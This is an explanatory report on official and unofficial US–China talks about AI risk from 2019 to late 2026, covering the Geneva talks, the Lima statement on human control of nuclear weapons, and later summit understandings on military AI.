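# US–China talks on AI: government channels and unofficial dialogues

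## What are official and unofficial channels, and who takes part?

The United States and China discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) through official and unofficial channels. Officially, the two governments hold talks, their presidents raise the subject at summits, and their diplomats negotiate over it at the United Nations. In unofficial dialogues, scholars, scientists, retired officials and company staff from both countries meet but cannot commit their governments. These dialogues have covered AI and national security since 2019. By December 2026 the two governments had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but they had not signed a treaty on AI.

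The United States and China matter more to AI risk than any other pair of countries because they lead the technology's development. A precaution that only one of them took would do little about the other's models. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from a UN conference, the former US officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman said that both governments fear terrorists or criminals using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that the two countries could "sleepwalk" into a war neither wanted. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made a similar case for talks in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), calling the countries "two leading AI powers" that need to work together on governing AI. Edelman cautioned that neither state has a monopoly on the technology. Private companies invented modern AI with a lot of help from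 universities, and an agreement between governments still has to reach those companies.

### Track 1, Track 2 and the space between

Diplomats sort contacts into numbered tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. This is what most people picture as diplomacy, with two governments negotiating an official agreement, according to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Officials in these talks speak under instructions and can make promises that agencies at home then have to act on. For the same reason, they rarely say anything their superiors have not cleared, and the talks depend on the general state of relations and on who is in office. The channel that the United States and China opened in Geneva in May 2024, at their first meeting on AI, did not survive the next change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic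 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Track 2 means unofficial talks among people who hold no government post, including former officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop (2024) before one such meeting that the point was to have the candid discussions that governments might be unable to have officially. Participants can try out an idea that no minister has approved, and both governments can disown it if it goes badly. They also have more time than serving officials, who, as Edelman pointed out from experience of both roles, cannot sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write a fifty-page study of each problem. But Track 2 participants cannot promise that a government will do anything, and Edelman conceded that they can never claim more access than officials have.

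In Track 1.5 dialogues, private experts meet with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, distinguishes Track 1.5 from Track 2 by the presence of these officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear issues that brought together think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials. Officials who attend hear the arguments directly instead of reading about them in a memo. The discussion probably loses some candour, since officials speaking in a personal capacity still have their careers to consider. A Track 1.5 meeting commits a government no more than a Track 2 meeting does.

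The tracks are not sharply separated. Peter Jones, in *What Is Track Two Diplomacy?*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, observed that participants range from people with no connection to official life, through private citizens very close to their governments, to officials acting in a private capacity. The middle group includes leaders of an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing that China's Foreign Ministry relies on for advice on AI. The institute's founding dean, Xue Lan, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and its honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. If an American meets either of them unofficially, Chinese officials may well hear about the conversation.

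The phrase "track two" comes from the Cold War. William Davidson, a psychiatrist, and Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, introduced it in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), an article about what Americans and Russians could usefully discuss, published in the winter 1981–82 issue of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The number simply distinguished unofficial attempts to settle differences from official diplomacy, which was track one. The article described unofficial contact as "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", a line Montville quoted a quarter of a century later in *Track Two Diplomacy*. In 1987 he defined it more cautiously, saying that unofficial talks help official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and are "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments. The 1987 definition fits the US–China meetings on AI better, since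 their participants mostly start from mutual interest and make no claim to goodwill.

Many of Montville's colleagues thought Track 2 was irrelevant or a nuisance. Americans have long been suspicious of private diplomacy. Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after a Dr Logan went to Paris on his own to discuss relations with France. Under the act, a citizen who corresponds with a foreign government without authority, in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States, can be fined or imprisoned for up to three years. Jones, who is sympathetic to Track 2, regrets that it came to be called "diplomacy", because the people who practise it are not diplomats.

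### How unofficial talks can affect policy

The most direct route is for participants to pass ideas to officials. They brief people they know in government and leave a proposal that someone may use when a summit approaches and the agenda has a gap. Edelman compared this with a UN expert group on cybersecurity he took part in, where experts try to guess where policy is going and work out a common understanding, and governments then adopt some of it or reject it. Unofficial talks can also get governments used to the idea of meeting at all. Brookings, a Washington think tank, runs a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University. After the presidents endorsed government talks in November 2023, Brookings wrote that both sides had worked discreetly, partly so that officials could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly on these questions.

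How often officials adopt ideas from unofficial dialogues is hard to establish. The participants are best placed to know, but they have reason to judge their own efforts favorably, and the deniability that makes an idea safe to borrow also hides its source. In an account published by Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, a practitioner writes that officials now actively seek advice from Track 1.5 and Track 2 circles, though some, especially in the Middle East, still regard the work as "unnecessary background noise". In *Track 2 Dialogues*, written for the United States Institute of Peace, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) reviewed the evidence and built a model of which form of dialogue might be useful under which circumstances, a question that is easier to answer than whether Track 2 "works".

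Unofficial dialogues can also influence policy through the people who take part. Someone who has argued with a foreign counterpart for years knows what that person means by a phrase, and may one day hold an office where that knowledge is useful. The standard example is the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. A Norwegian scholar began the contacts unofficially, and many of the negotiators had already been meeting in unofficial dialogues for years. When one of the Palestinians fell gravely ill during the talks, the press reported Israelis in tears at his bedside. Montville, who tells the story, cautions that trust between negotiators does not automatically extend to national leaders, who may have little of it, or to the public. In the US–China case, much of the visible movement is from government into Track 2. Shanahan, Edelman and Hass had all left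 government when they took up this work. But Washington replaces many of its senior officials with each new administration, so a former official in a Track 2 dialogue can be back in office a few years later.

In the remaining route, two unofficial delegations agree on a text and publish it, and a government that later needs wording on the subject can use language that specialists from the other country have already accepted. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing in October 2025, the eighth round in a series that the committee runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry took part, and semiconductors were among their subjects. Despite the word "agreement" in its title, the document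 binds neither government, and its wording is useful only if officials choose to use it.

### What official contacts produce, and how far it binds

Governments record their talks with each other in several ways. The weakest is the readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. It does not commit the other side to anything, and each government chooses what to leave out. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It included no reply from Trump to these remarks and did not mention computer chips, although Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI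 chips and export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) among the big disputes still open.

Parallel statements are a little more binding. Each government issues its own text, but the contents match because officials have agreed on them beforehand. The September 2026 agreement took this form, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two nearly identical versions together. However, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "in November 2026". Despite such small differences, which separate texts allow, the statements were an advance on May 2026, when the Chinese government presented the plan for AI talks as a formal result of the Beijing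 summit but the US government had issued no matching statement a month later.

In a joint statement, the two governments approve every word of a single document, so neither can later claim to have understood something different. The promise is political and can't be enforced in court, but a government that breaks it damages its reputation and faces whatever response the other side chooses.

A UN General Assembly resolution goes through a formal procedure and carries the authority of the whole membership, and UN bodies can build later work on it. However, it is a recommendation and does not legally bind the countries that vote for it. Ranking it above the joint statement is debatable, because wording that nearly two hundred countries can accept tends to be general, and a precise commitment between two governments may constrain them more in practice.

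A treaty, by contrast, creates obligations under international law, and it can include verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other complies. It is also much harder to conclude. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and in China the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties. Everything the two governments have agreed with each other on AI falls well short of a treaty and is recorded in readouts and parallel statements.

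### The main government bodies

On the American side:

- The White House prepares the president's summits, and its National Security Council led the Geneva talks together with the State Department.
- The State Department conducts diplomacy and has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability.
- The Treasury matters because its secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the trade negotiations from which the 2026 dialogue grew; he set out the dialogue's aims in a speech that *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.
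- The Commerce Department administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot block a release.

On the Chinese side:

- The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks on AI and led its delegation in Geneva.
- The Commerce Ministry handles trade talks and China's own export controls, and announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the September 2026 trade round had included a first dialogue on AI.
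- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content, data and algorithms, and companies must register generative AI services with it.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and took part in the 2024 talks as a supporting agency, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of research institutes, founded in 2025; some of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

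Asia Society criticizes both lists because most of the bodies able to judge an advanced model lack the power to make decisions about it. Neither list includes the companies that build the models.

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Channel | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Track 2 | Brookings and Tsinghua University begin a dialogue on AI and national security |
| October 2023 | Track 2 | Chinese and Western scientists hold their first International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England |
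| 15 November 2023 | Track 1 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorse government talks on AI at Woodside, California |
| 21 March 2024 | United Nations | The General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on AI that China co-sponsors |
| 14 May 2024 | Track 1 | The two governments hold their first meeting on AI, in Geneva |
| 1 July 2024 | United Nations | The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI that the United States co-sponsors |
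| 16 November 2024 | Track 1 | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Track 2 | The digital economy dialogue agrees a consensus text in Beijing |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Track 1 | Donald Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and, by China's account, agree to hold government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Track 1 | Trade negotiators hold a first dialogue on AI within their eighth round |
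| 23–25 September 2026 | Track 1 | Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree on the SI Dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Track 1 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December 2026 | Track 1 | Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |

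## How did the Woodside agreement lead to the Geneva talks of 2024?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California, while both were in the state for a summit of Pacific Rim economies. AI was a minor topic among many. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed thirty-three former Biden officials for a study published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describe the main bargain as one about fentanyl, in which China would act against suppliers of the drug's chemical ingredients and the United States would lift sanctions on a Chinese police laboratory. The presidents also agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces. On AI they agreed only to hold talks, and their officials took six months to arrange one meeting.

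### The wording at Woodside, and the pledge that did not come

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, which says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) reports that the presidents agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on narcotics. It does not mention AI risk or AI safety. According to the Chinese text, Xi named AI and climate change as fields where the two countries have common interests, and complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

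The two governments had agreed to meet without agreeing on the subject. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most capable systems. The Chinese wording was broad enough to cover general cooperation on AI as well as complaints about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. Beijing still publicized the agreement, through a separate Xinhua bulletin titled *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

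Press coverage that week had suggested a much bigger outcome. Days before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, a South China Morning Post exclusive by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Specialists immediately doubted it. "I would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge," wrote Bishop (2023) in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, an issue of his newsletter on China. He had heard that a working group was possible. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* also quoted his view that Beijing wanted such a group in order "to complain about tech controls", which proved a fair forecast of the Geneva talks.

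The doubters had good reasons. Neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its military use of AI, and an American president arguably could not promise one without Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Washington had also just removed a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons from a declaration it was asking other countries to endorse, because the sentence could become an obstacle. If friendly governments wanted more discussion of that point, China was unlikely to make a quick pledge. After the summit Biden told reporters only that experts from both countries would meet to discuss "risk and safety issues". The presidents did not reach a statement on nuclear weapons until they met in Lima a year later.

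### Six months of preparation

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, handled the arrangements. They had been meeting privately since May 2023, and met again in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 for what the Council on Foreign Relations described as twelve hours of negotiations. AI was one of many subjects, along with Taiwan, Ukraine and the Red Sea. Magnier, in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, reported progress towards opening an AI dialogue in the spring.

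Accounts differ on when the two sides agreed to hold the talks. American officials told reporters that Sullivan and Wang had decided in Bangkok to hold the first round in the spring, according to NY1 (2024), a New York news channel. Martina and Hunnicutt, in the Reuters report *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, placed the agreement in April, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang in Beijing. The two sides probably agreed on the season in Bangkok and on the meeting itself in Beijing. Blinken was in China from 24 to 26 April, less than three weeks before the talks opened.

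Between the Woodside agreement and the Geneva talks, officials from the two countries held a series of discussions about the agenda, and the Americans consulted allies to bring what they called a "unified message". The agreement on AI took longer to carry out than the others made at Woodside. The two countries' top generals had spoken by telephone in December and military officials had met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

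On 10 May, the Friday before the meeting, senior US officials told reporters to expect little from it. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quoted one of them saying that the talks would involve no "particular deliverables" and would be "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", with an emphasis on advanced systems. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) reported that the two sides would also explain how each defined "risk" and "safety", and would not issue a joint statement. Asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, an official declined to prejudge specifics, although the State Department had been pressing China to match an American commitment on the subject.

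The officials were firmer about what they would not discuss. They ruled out any technical collaboration or joint research, and said that American "technology protection policies", chiefly the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". This was understandable, since Washington regarded the controls as a matter of national security and did not want to bargain them away in exchange for talks. But it excluded the subject Xi had raised at Woodside, and left the Chinese delegation with little to gain from the American agenda.

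### The meeting in Geneva

The delegations met behind closed doors on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own summary the next day. The comparison below uses the White House readout and the official English version of the Chinese summary, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Details about the Chinese delegation come from the fuller Chinese text that Geopolitechs translated.

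| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Bodies taking part | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
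| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if rich and poor countries are to benefit from it | AI must be beneficial, safe and fair, and the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |
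| What should follow | Open lines of communication on AI risk | Continued work on what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that a White House spokesperson did not elaborate on what "misuse" meant. Their Associated Press report mentioned China's large digital surveillance system alongside the charge. Geopolitechs guessed that "misuse" referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggested that American officials needed to raise these issues in an election year. The Chinese complaint was about export controls on AI chips and similar measures. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese wording as "restrictions and pressure", which is milder than "repression" in the official translation, so the harshness is partly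 due to the official translator's choice of word.

Only the Chinese text records a shared conclusion, the uncontroversial one that AI brings both opportunities and risks. The two sides disagreed sharply about who should write the rules for AI. China wanted a global framework and standards built through the UN, while the Americans spoke of "global consensus" and avoided endorsing the UN as the place to reach it.

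According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegation sought to reverse the tightening of American technology controls and proposed that the two countries consider joint AI research projects. Four days earlier, US officials had publicly ruled out both. The talks ended without a joint statement, as planned, and neither side indicated whether or when they would meet again, *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reported.

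### Two differently built delegations

The usual explanation for the poor fit is that the governments sent different kinds of people. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that Beijing chose the Foreign Ministry department that manages relations with the United States rather than the arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance. It inferred that China saw the dialogue mostly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had seen talks on climate change, and that AI safety was a secondary concern. The Americans sent officials who worked on technology and security, and seemed to want a specialist exchange.

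This is plausible, though it rests heavily on one appointment. A department for North America would routinely handle most talks with Washington, and the rest of the Chinese list had plenty of expertise, including four bodies that fund AI research, plan industrial policy or regulate the companies that build models. The difference lay more in who spoke for the delegation. A diplomat responsible for the whole relationship will naturally judge a proposal on AI risk by how it affects that relationship, and in 2024 the export controls were one of the worst sources of friction in it.

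It is harder to say whether the American team had enough technical expertise for the conversation it wanted. Geopolitechs counted its leaders among the highest-level US officials in technology and national security. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, called the officials on both sides "mid-level". Neither description settles the question, because a senior technology policy official may not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The White House named the two leaders and three institutions but no scientists, and did not say whether the Commerce Department had sent its export control officials or its model testers. Neither government listed its defense ministry, which limited what the delegations could usefully say about military AI.

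### What American officials said later

The Los Angeles Times published the fullest account of the atmosphere at the talks two years later, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The account of high hopes is hard to reconcile with the press call of 10 May, in which officials promised almost nothing. Officials often play down a meeting in public while hoping for more in private, but disappointment may also have affected what the attendees remembered.

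Sullivan, who had set up the talks but did not lead them, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought the Chinese were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) was coming and would change everything. In his view, talk of systems escaping human control therefore struck them as abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI. He believed Xi and Wang had accepted the need for cooperation in principle, but with much less urgency than Washington.

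Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, is more skeptical. He doubts that China was ever uninterested in general AI or ignorant of its risks, and says it fell behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. If he is right, the indifference in Geneva was at least partly a bargaining position. But his evidence is mostly about Chinese engineers, who follow American work closely, and their reaction to Mythos, a powerful model that the American company Anthropic introduced in 2026. That is weak evidence of what Foreign Ministry officials believed in May 2024. Sullivan's explanation fits that date better, and an official who finds the danger abstract has more reason to suspect a trap when a rival insists the danger is real.

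Geopolitechs, whose writer had attended several discussions between Chinese and American experts in the months before Geneva, reported that the Americans kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and how far the export controls would go. Some thought China was ahead on regulation, because Chinese companies already had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while the United States had voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not survive the election. These experts had little confidence that Washington would hold American companies to whatever it asked of Chinese ones.

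### Why no second round met before January 2025

Both governments had said they wanted to keep talking. On 6 June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said publicly that the United States was interested in continuing, and suggested that the two sides could compare how they were aligning frontier systems with human values. Geopolitechs later reported that the two governments had agreed to a second round. They did not hold it while Biden was in office, and the reasons can only be inferred.

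Timing explains much of why no second round followed. The Geneva talks came six months after the Woodside meeting. Another six months of preparation would have put the next round in mid-November, after the American presidential election, when the Chinese delegation would have been meeting an outgoing administration. An earlier round would have needed pressure from top leaders, and AI was one of many issues competing for their attention. At Sullivan's press conference in Beijing in August 2024, a Chinese reporter said that more than twenty communication mechanisms had been set up or resumed since the San Francisco summit, according to the White House transcript.

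Relations were also worsening in the areas that mattered most to China. During 2024 the Biden administration added tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, solar panels and metals, and new restrictions on investment, quantum computing and AI. In July China suspended talks on nuclear arms in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chivvis and Hsia write that Beijing often treated such talks as rewards for good American behavior, whereas Washington saw them as the least that rivals owed each other. If China viewed the AI talks this way, it had little reason to hurry into a second round, though nobody has shown that it withheld one as punishment.

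The little high-level effort on AI went into the nuclear statement for Lima, which took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. A short text that the presidents could announce was probably a better use of the last months than another exchange of views between officials.

Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. A week after Geneva, RSIS had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. When the administration changed, no further meeting was scheduled. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the governments next held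 a dialogue on AI in September 2026.

### What the talks achieved

The American aims for Geneva were modest, and the meeting itself met some of them. The White House had announced that the two governments would exchange views on how they understood the risks of advanced AI and sought to address them, and they did. The Americans learned that their counterparts did not share their main worry, which was unwelcome but useful to know. Sullivan says Geneva produced no "significant results" but identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He has a stake in how the talks are judged, and neither government's readout lists those areas. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still counted it a success that the two sides could sit down calmly at all.

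The officials had also described a larger purpose, "opening a channel for communication". The talks failed to do this, as no second meeting followed. Neither government announced a working group, a regular schedule or a contact point, any of which might have outlasted the officials involved. The talks also did not produce the emergency line that, by the Los Angeles Times's account, Xi and Wang had seemed to favor at Woodside.

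The Geneva meeting may have helped the negotiation of the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, reached later in 2024, but it probably did not start it. *China-US launch AI dialogue* states that the meeting "produced" the agreement, whereas Sullivan says the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. If he is right, work on it began no later than the Woodside summit, six months before the delegations met in Geneva.

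## What have the presidents agreed about human control of weapons?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second agreement would cover far more weapons than the first, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

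### The Lima statement

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point. The two governments' accounts therefore matched in substance, unlike their accounts of the Woodside meeting.

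Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. WUTC (2024), a public radio station in Tennessee, reported that China had never made it in any setting. Most of the American readout repeated the one from Woodside. *Reading between the lines*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the sentence on nuclear weapons the one notable development. It connected the sentence with worry about Russia's nuclear threats, which suggests that AI was not the only reason for including it.

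The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. The link to AI comes from the preceding sentence, on the risks of AI systems, and from Sullivan, who presented the statement as a step on AI safety. Leaving the term out is useful because the two governments did not have to agree on what counts as AI, and the wording rules out a simple automatic trigger as well as an advanced model. But they also left "human control" and "decision" undefined, and the word "maintain" implies that both already do what they were promising. The sentence on military AI is weaker still, since it names no weapon or practice that either side would give up.

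### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a government decides to use nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. The decision itself is a small part of it. Before a president decides, sensors must detect an attack, analysts must interpret the signals and advisers must present options. Afterwards, crews must receive the order, confirm that it is genuine and launch. AI could do some of the work at every stage.

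The Lima wording covers less than a promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. In a joint paper submitted to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that come before a decision, and "executing" covers the launch.

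| Stage | What AI could do | Lima statement, 2024 | US, British and French commitment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sort satellite and radar signals and report an attack | Leaves open | Covers, if the warning is critical to the decision |
| Analysis | Combine intelligence and estimate what the other side intends | Leaves open | Covers, if critical to the decision |
| Advice | Rank possible responses and predict the other side's reaction | Leaves open | Covers, if critical to the decision |
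| Targeting | Choose targets and update them as mobile launchers move | Unclear | Probably covers |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Covers | Covers |
| Release | Authenticate and transmit the order, and launch | Leaves open once a human has decided | Covers |

It is unclear whether the Lima statement covers targeting, because that depends on how much "the decision to use" includes. A leader who approves a strike might be approving a list of targets that people drew up and argued over for months, or one that software revised a minute earlier. On a narrow reading of the phrase, both would satisfy the statement.

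It is harder to say whether orders given in advance are consistent with the Lima statement. Suppose a government builds a system that will fire automatically if it detects nuclear explosions on home territory and loses contact with the leadership. A human would have decided to switch it on, perhaps years earlier, but nobody would decide to fire on the day. That surely goes against the intention of the statement, although the government could argue that it complies with the wording.

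### A false warning that a human believes

Both countries could comply with the Lima statement and the result could still be a catastrophe. Suppose one country's early-warning system uses a model to merge satellite and radar data, and the model wrongly reports twenty missiles on their way from the other country. Sunlight on high cloud has caused a false satellite reading, and a radar fault happens to fit the same pattern. A second model ranks the possible responses and puts immediate launch first, because the incoming missiles would destroy the country's own missiles in their silos. The president has perhaps ten minutes. He asks his officers whether they are sure, they check the same screen that showed the warning, and he orders the launch. Neither side could call this a breach of the statement, because a human made the decision.

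The president's mistake would be easy to make even with a very accurate system. A hypothetical system might never miss a real attack and raise a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on any given day were one in a million, then over a million days the system would produce one true alarm and about a thousand false ones, so a given alarm would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but real attacks are so rare that the problem would remain with any plausible numbers. A leader who has heard that the system is 99.9 percent accurate may well conclude that the missiles are almost certainly real.

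Militaries guard against this by comparing independent sensors. If a satellite indicates missiles but radar detects nothing, officers have a strong reason to doubt the satellite. If one model merges the two data streams before anyone looks at them, the officers may lose that check without noticing.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. Petrov had real control because he had separate information, a little time and a reason for doubt. He might have believed a more polished system with a better record. People tend to defer to automated advice, particularly under time pressure, and a promise that a human will decide does not change that.

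The 2022 commitment deals with the case better, since leaving a warning unexamined would plainly breach it. But a government could still say that an officer who watched the screen was "involved", because the three countries did not define that word.

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and could in principle wait until a strike had landed before responding. However, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe work on a force able to launch on warning of an attack. If the reports are right, each country's safety depends partly on the quality of the other's warning systems.

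### China's hesitation, and the votes since

American officials had been pressing China to match the 2022 commitment since before the Geneva talks, and unofficial groups of security experts had discussed the subject too. China did not publicly explain why it held back. It may have seen the American request as a distraction from its own proposal that nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also discloses very little about how it controls its arsenal, and a promise covering everything that informs a decision could lead to questions about those systems. The shorter Lima text was less likely to raise such questions, which was probably part of its appeal to Beijing, though the Americans may also have preferred to keep their own warning systems out of a text agreed with China.

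The two countries have a mixed record at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both the United States and China endorsed the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Xi accepted similar but narrower wording from Biden two months later, so China cannot have objected to the whole idea. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, thirty-five countries signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

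At the UN General Assembly in late 2025, the United States voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control and another on autonomous weapons. China abstained on the second. The American votes did not withdraw the Lima statement, since a nuclear power can accept the principle and still object to other countries writing rules for its arsenal. But the American position had clearly shifted since the Biden administration, which had used such forums to press China towards stronger language.

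### The Shenzhen understanding

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the newer promise in three ways in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

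The first of these promises covers every military decision, and neither country could easily keep it. American warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot. Bessent's second and third versions are limited to "major" actions, so they would permit all of this. They are probably closer to whatever the presidents discussed.

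Neither government appears to have published the text of any agreement. In China's readout, published by Xinhua, Xi's call for human control of AI does not mention weapons or military decisions. Bessent may have had this remark in mind, but it is weak evidence of an agreement because it expresses only Xi's view of what the two countries should do. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

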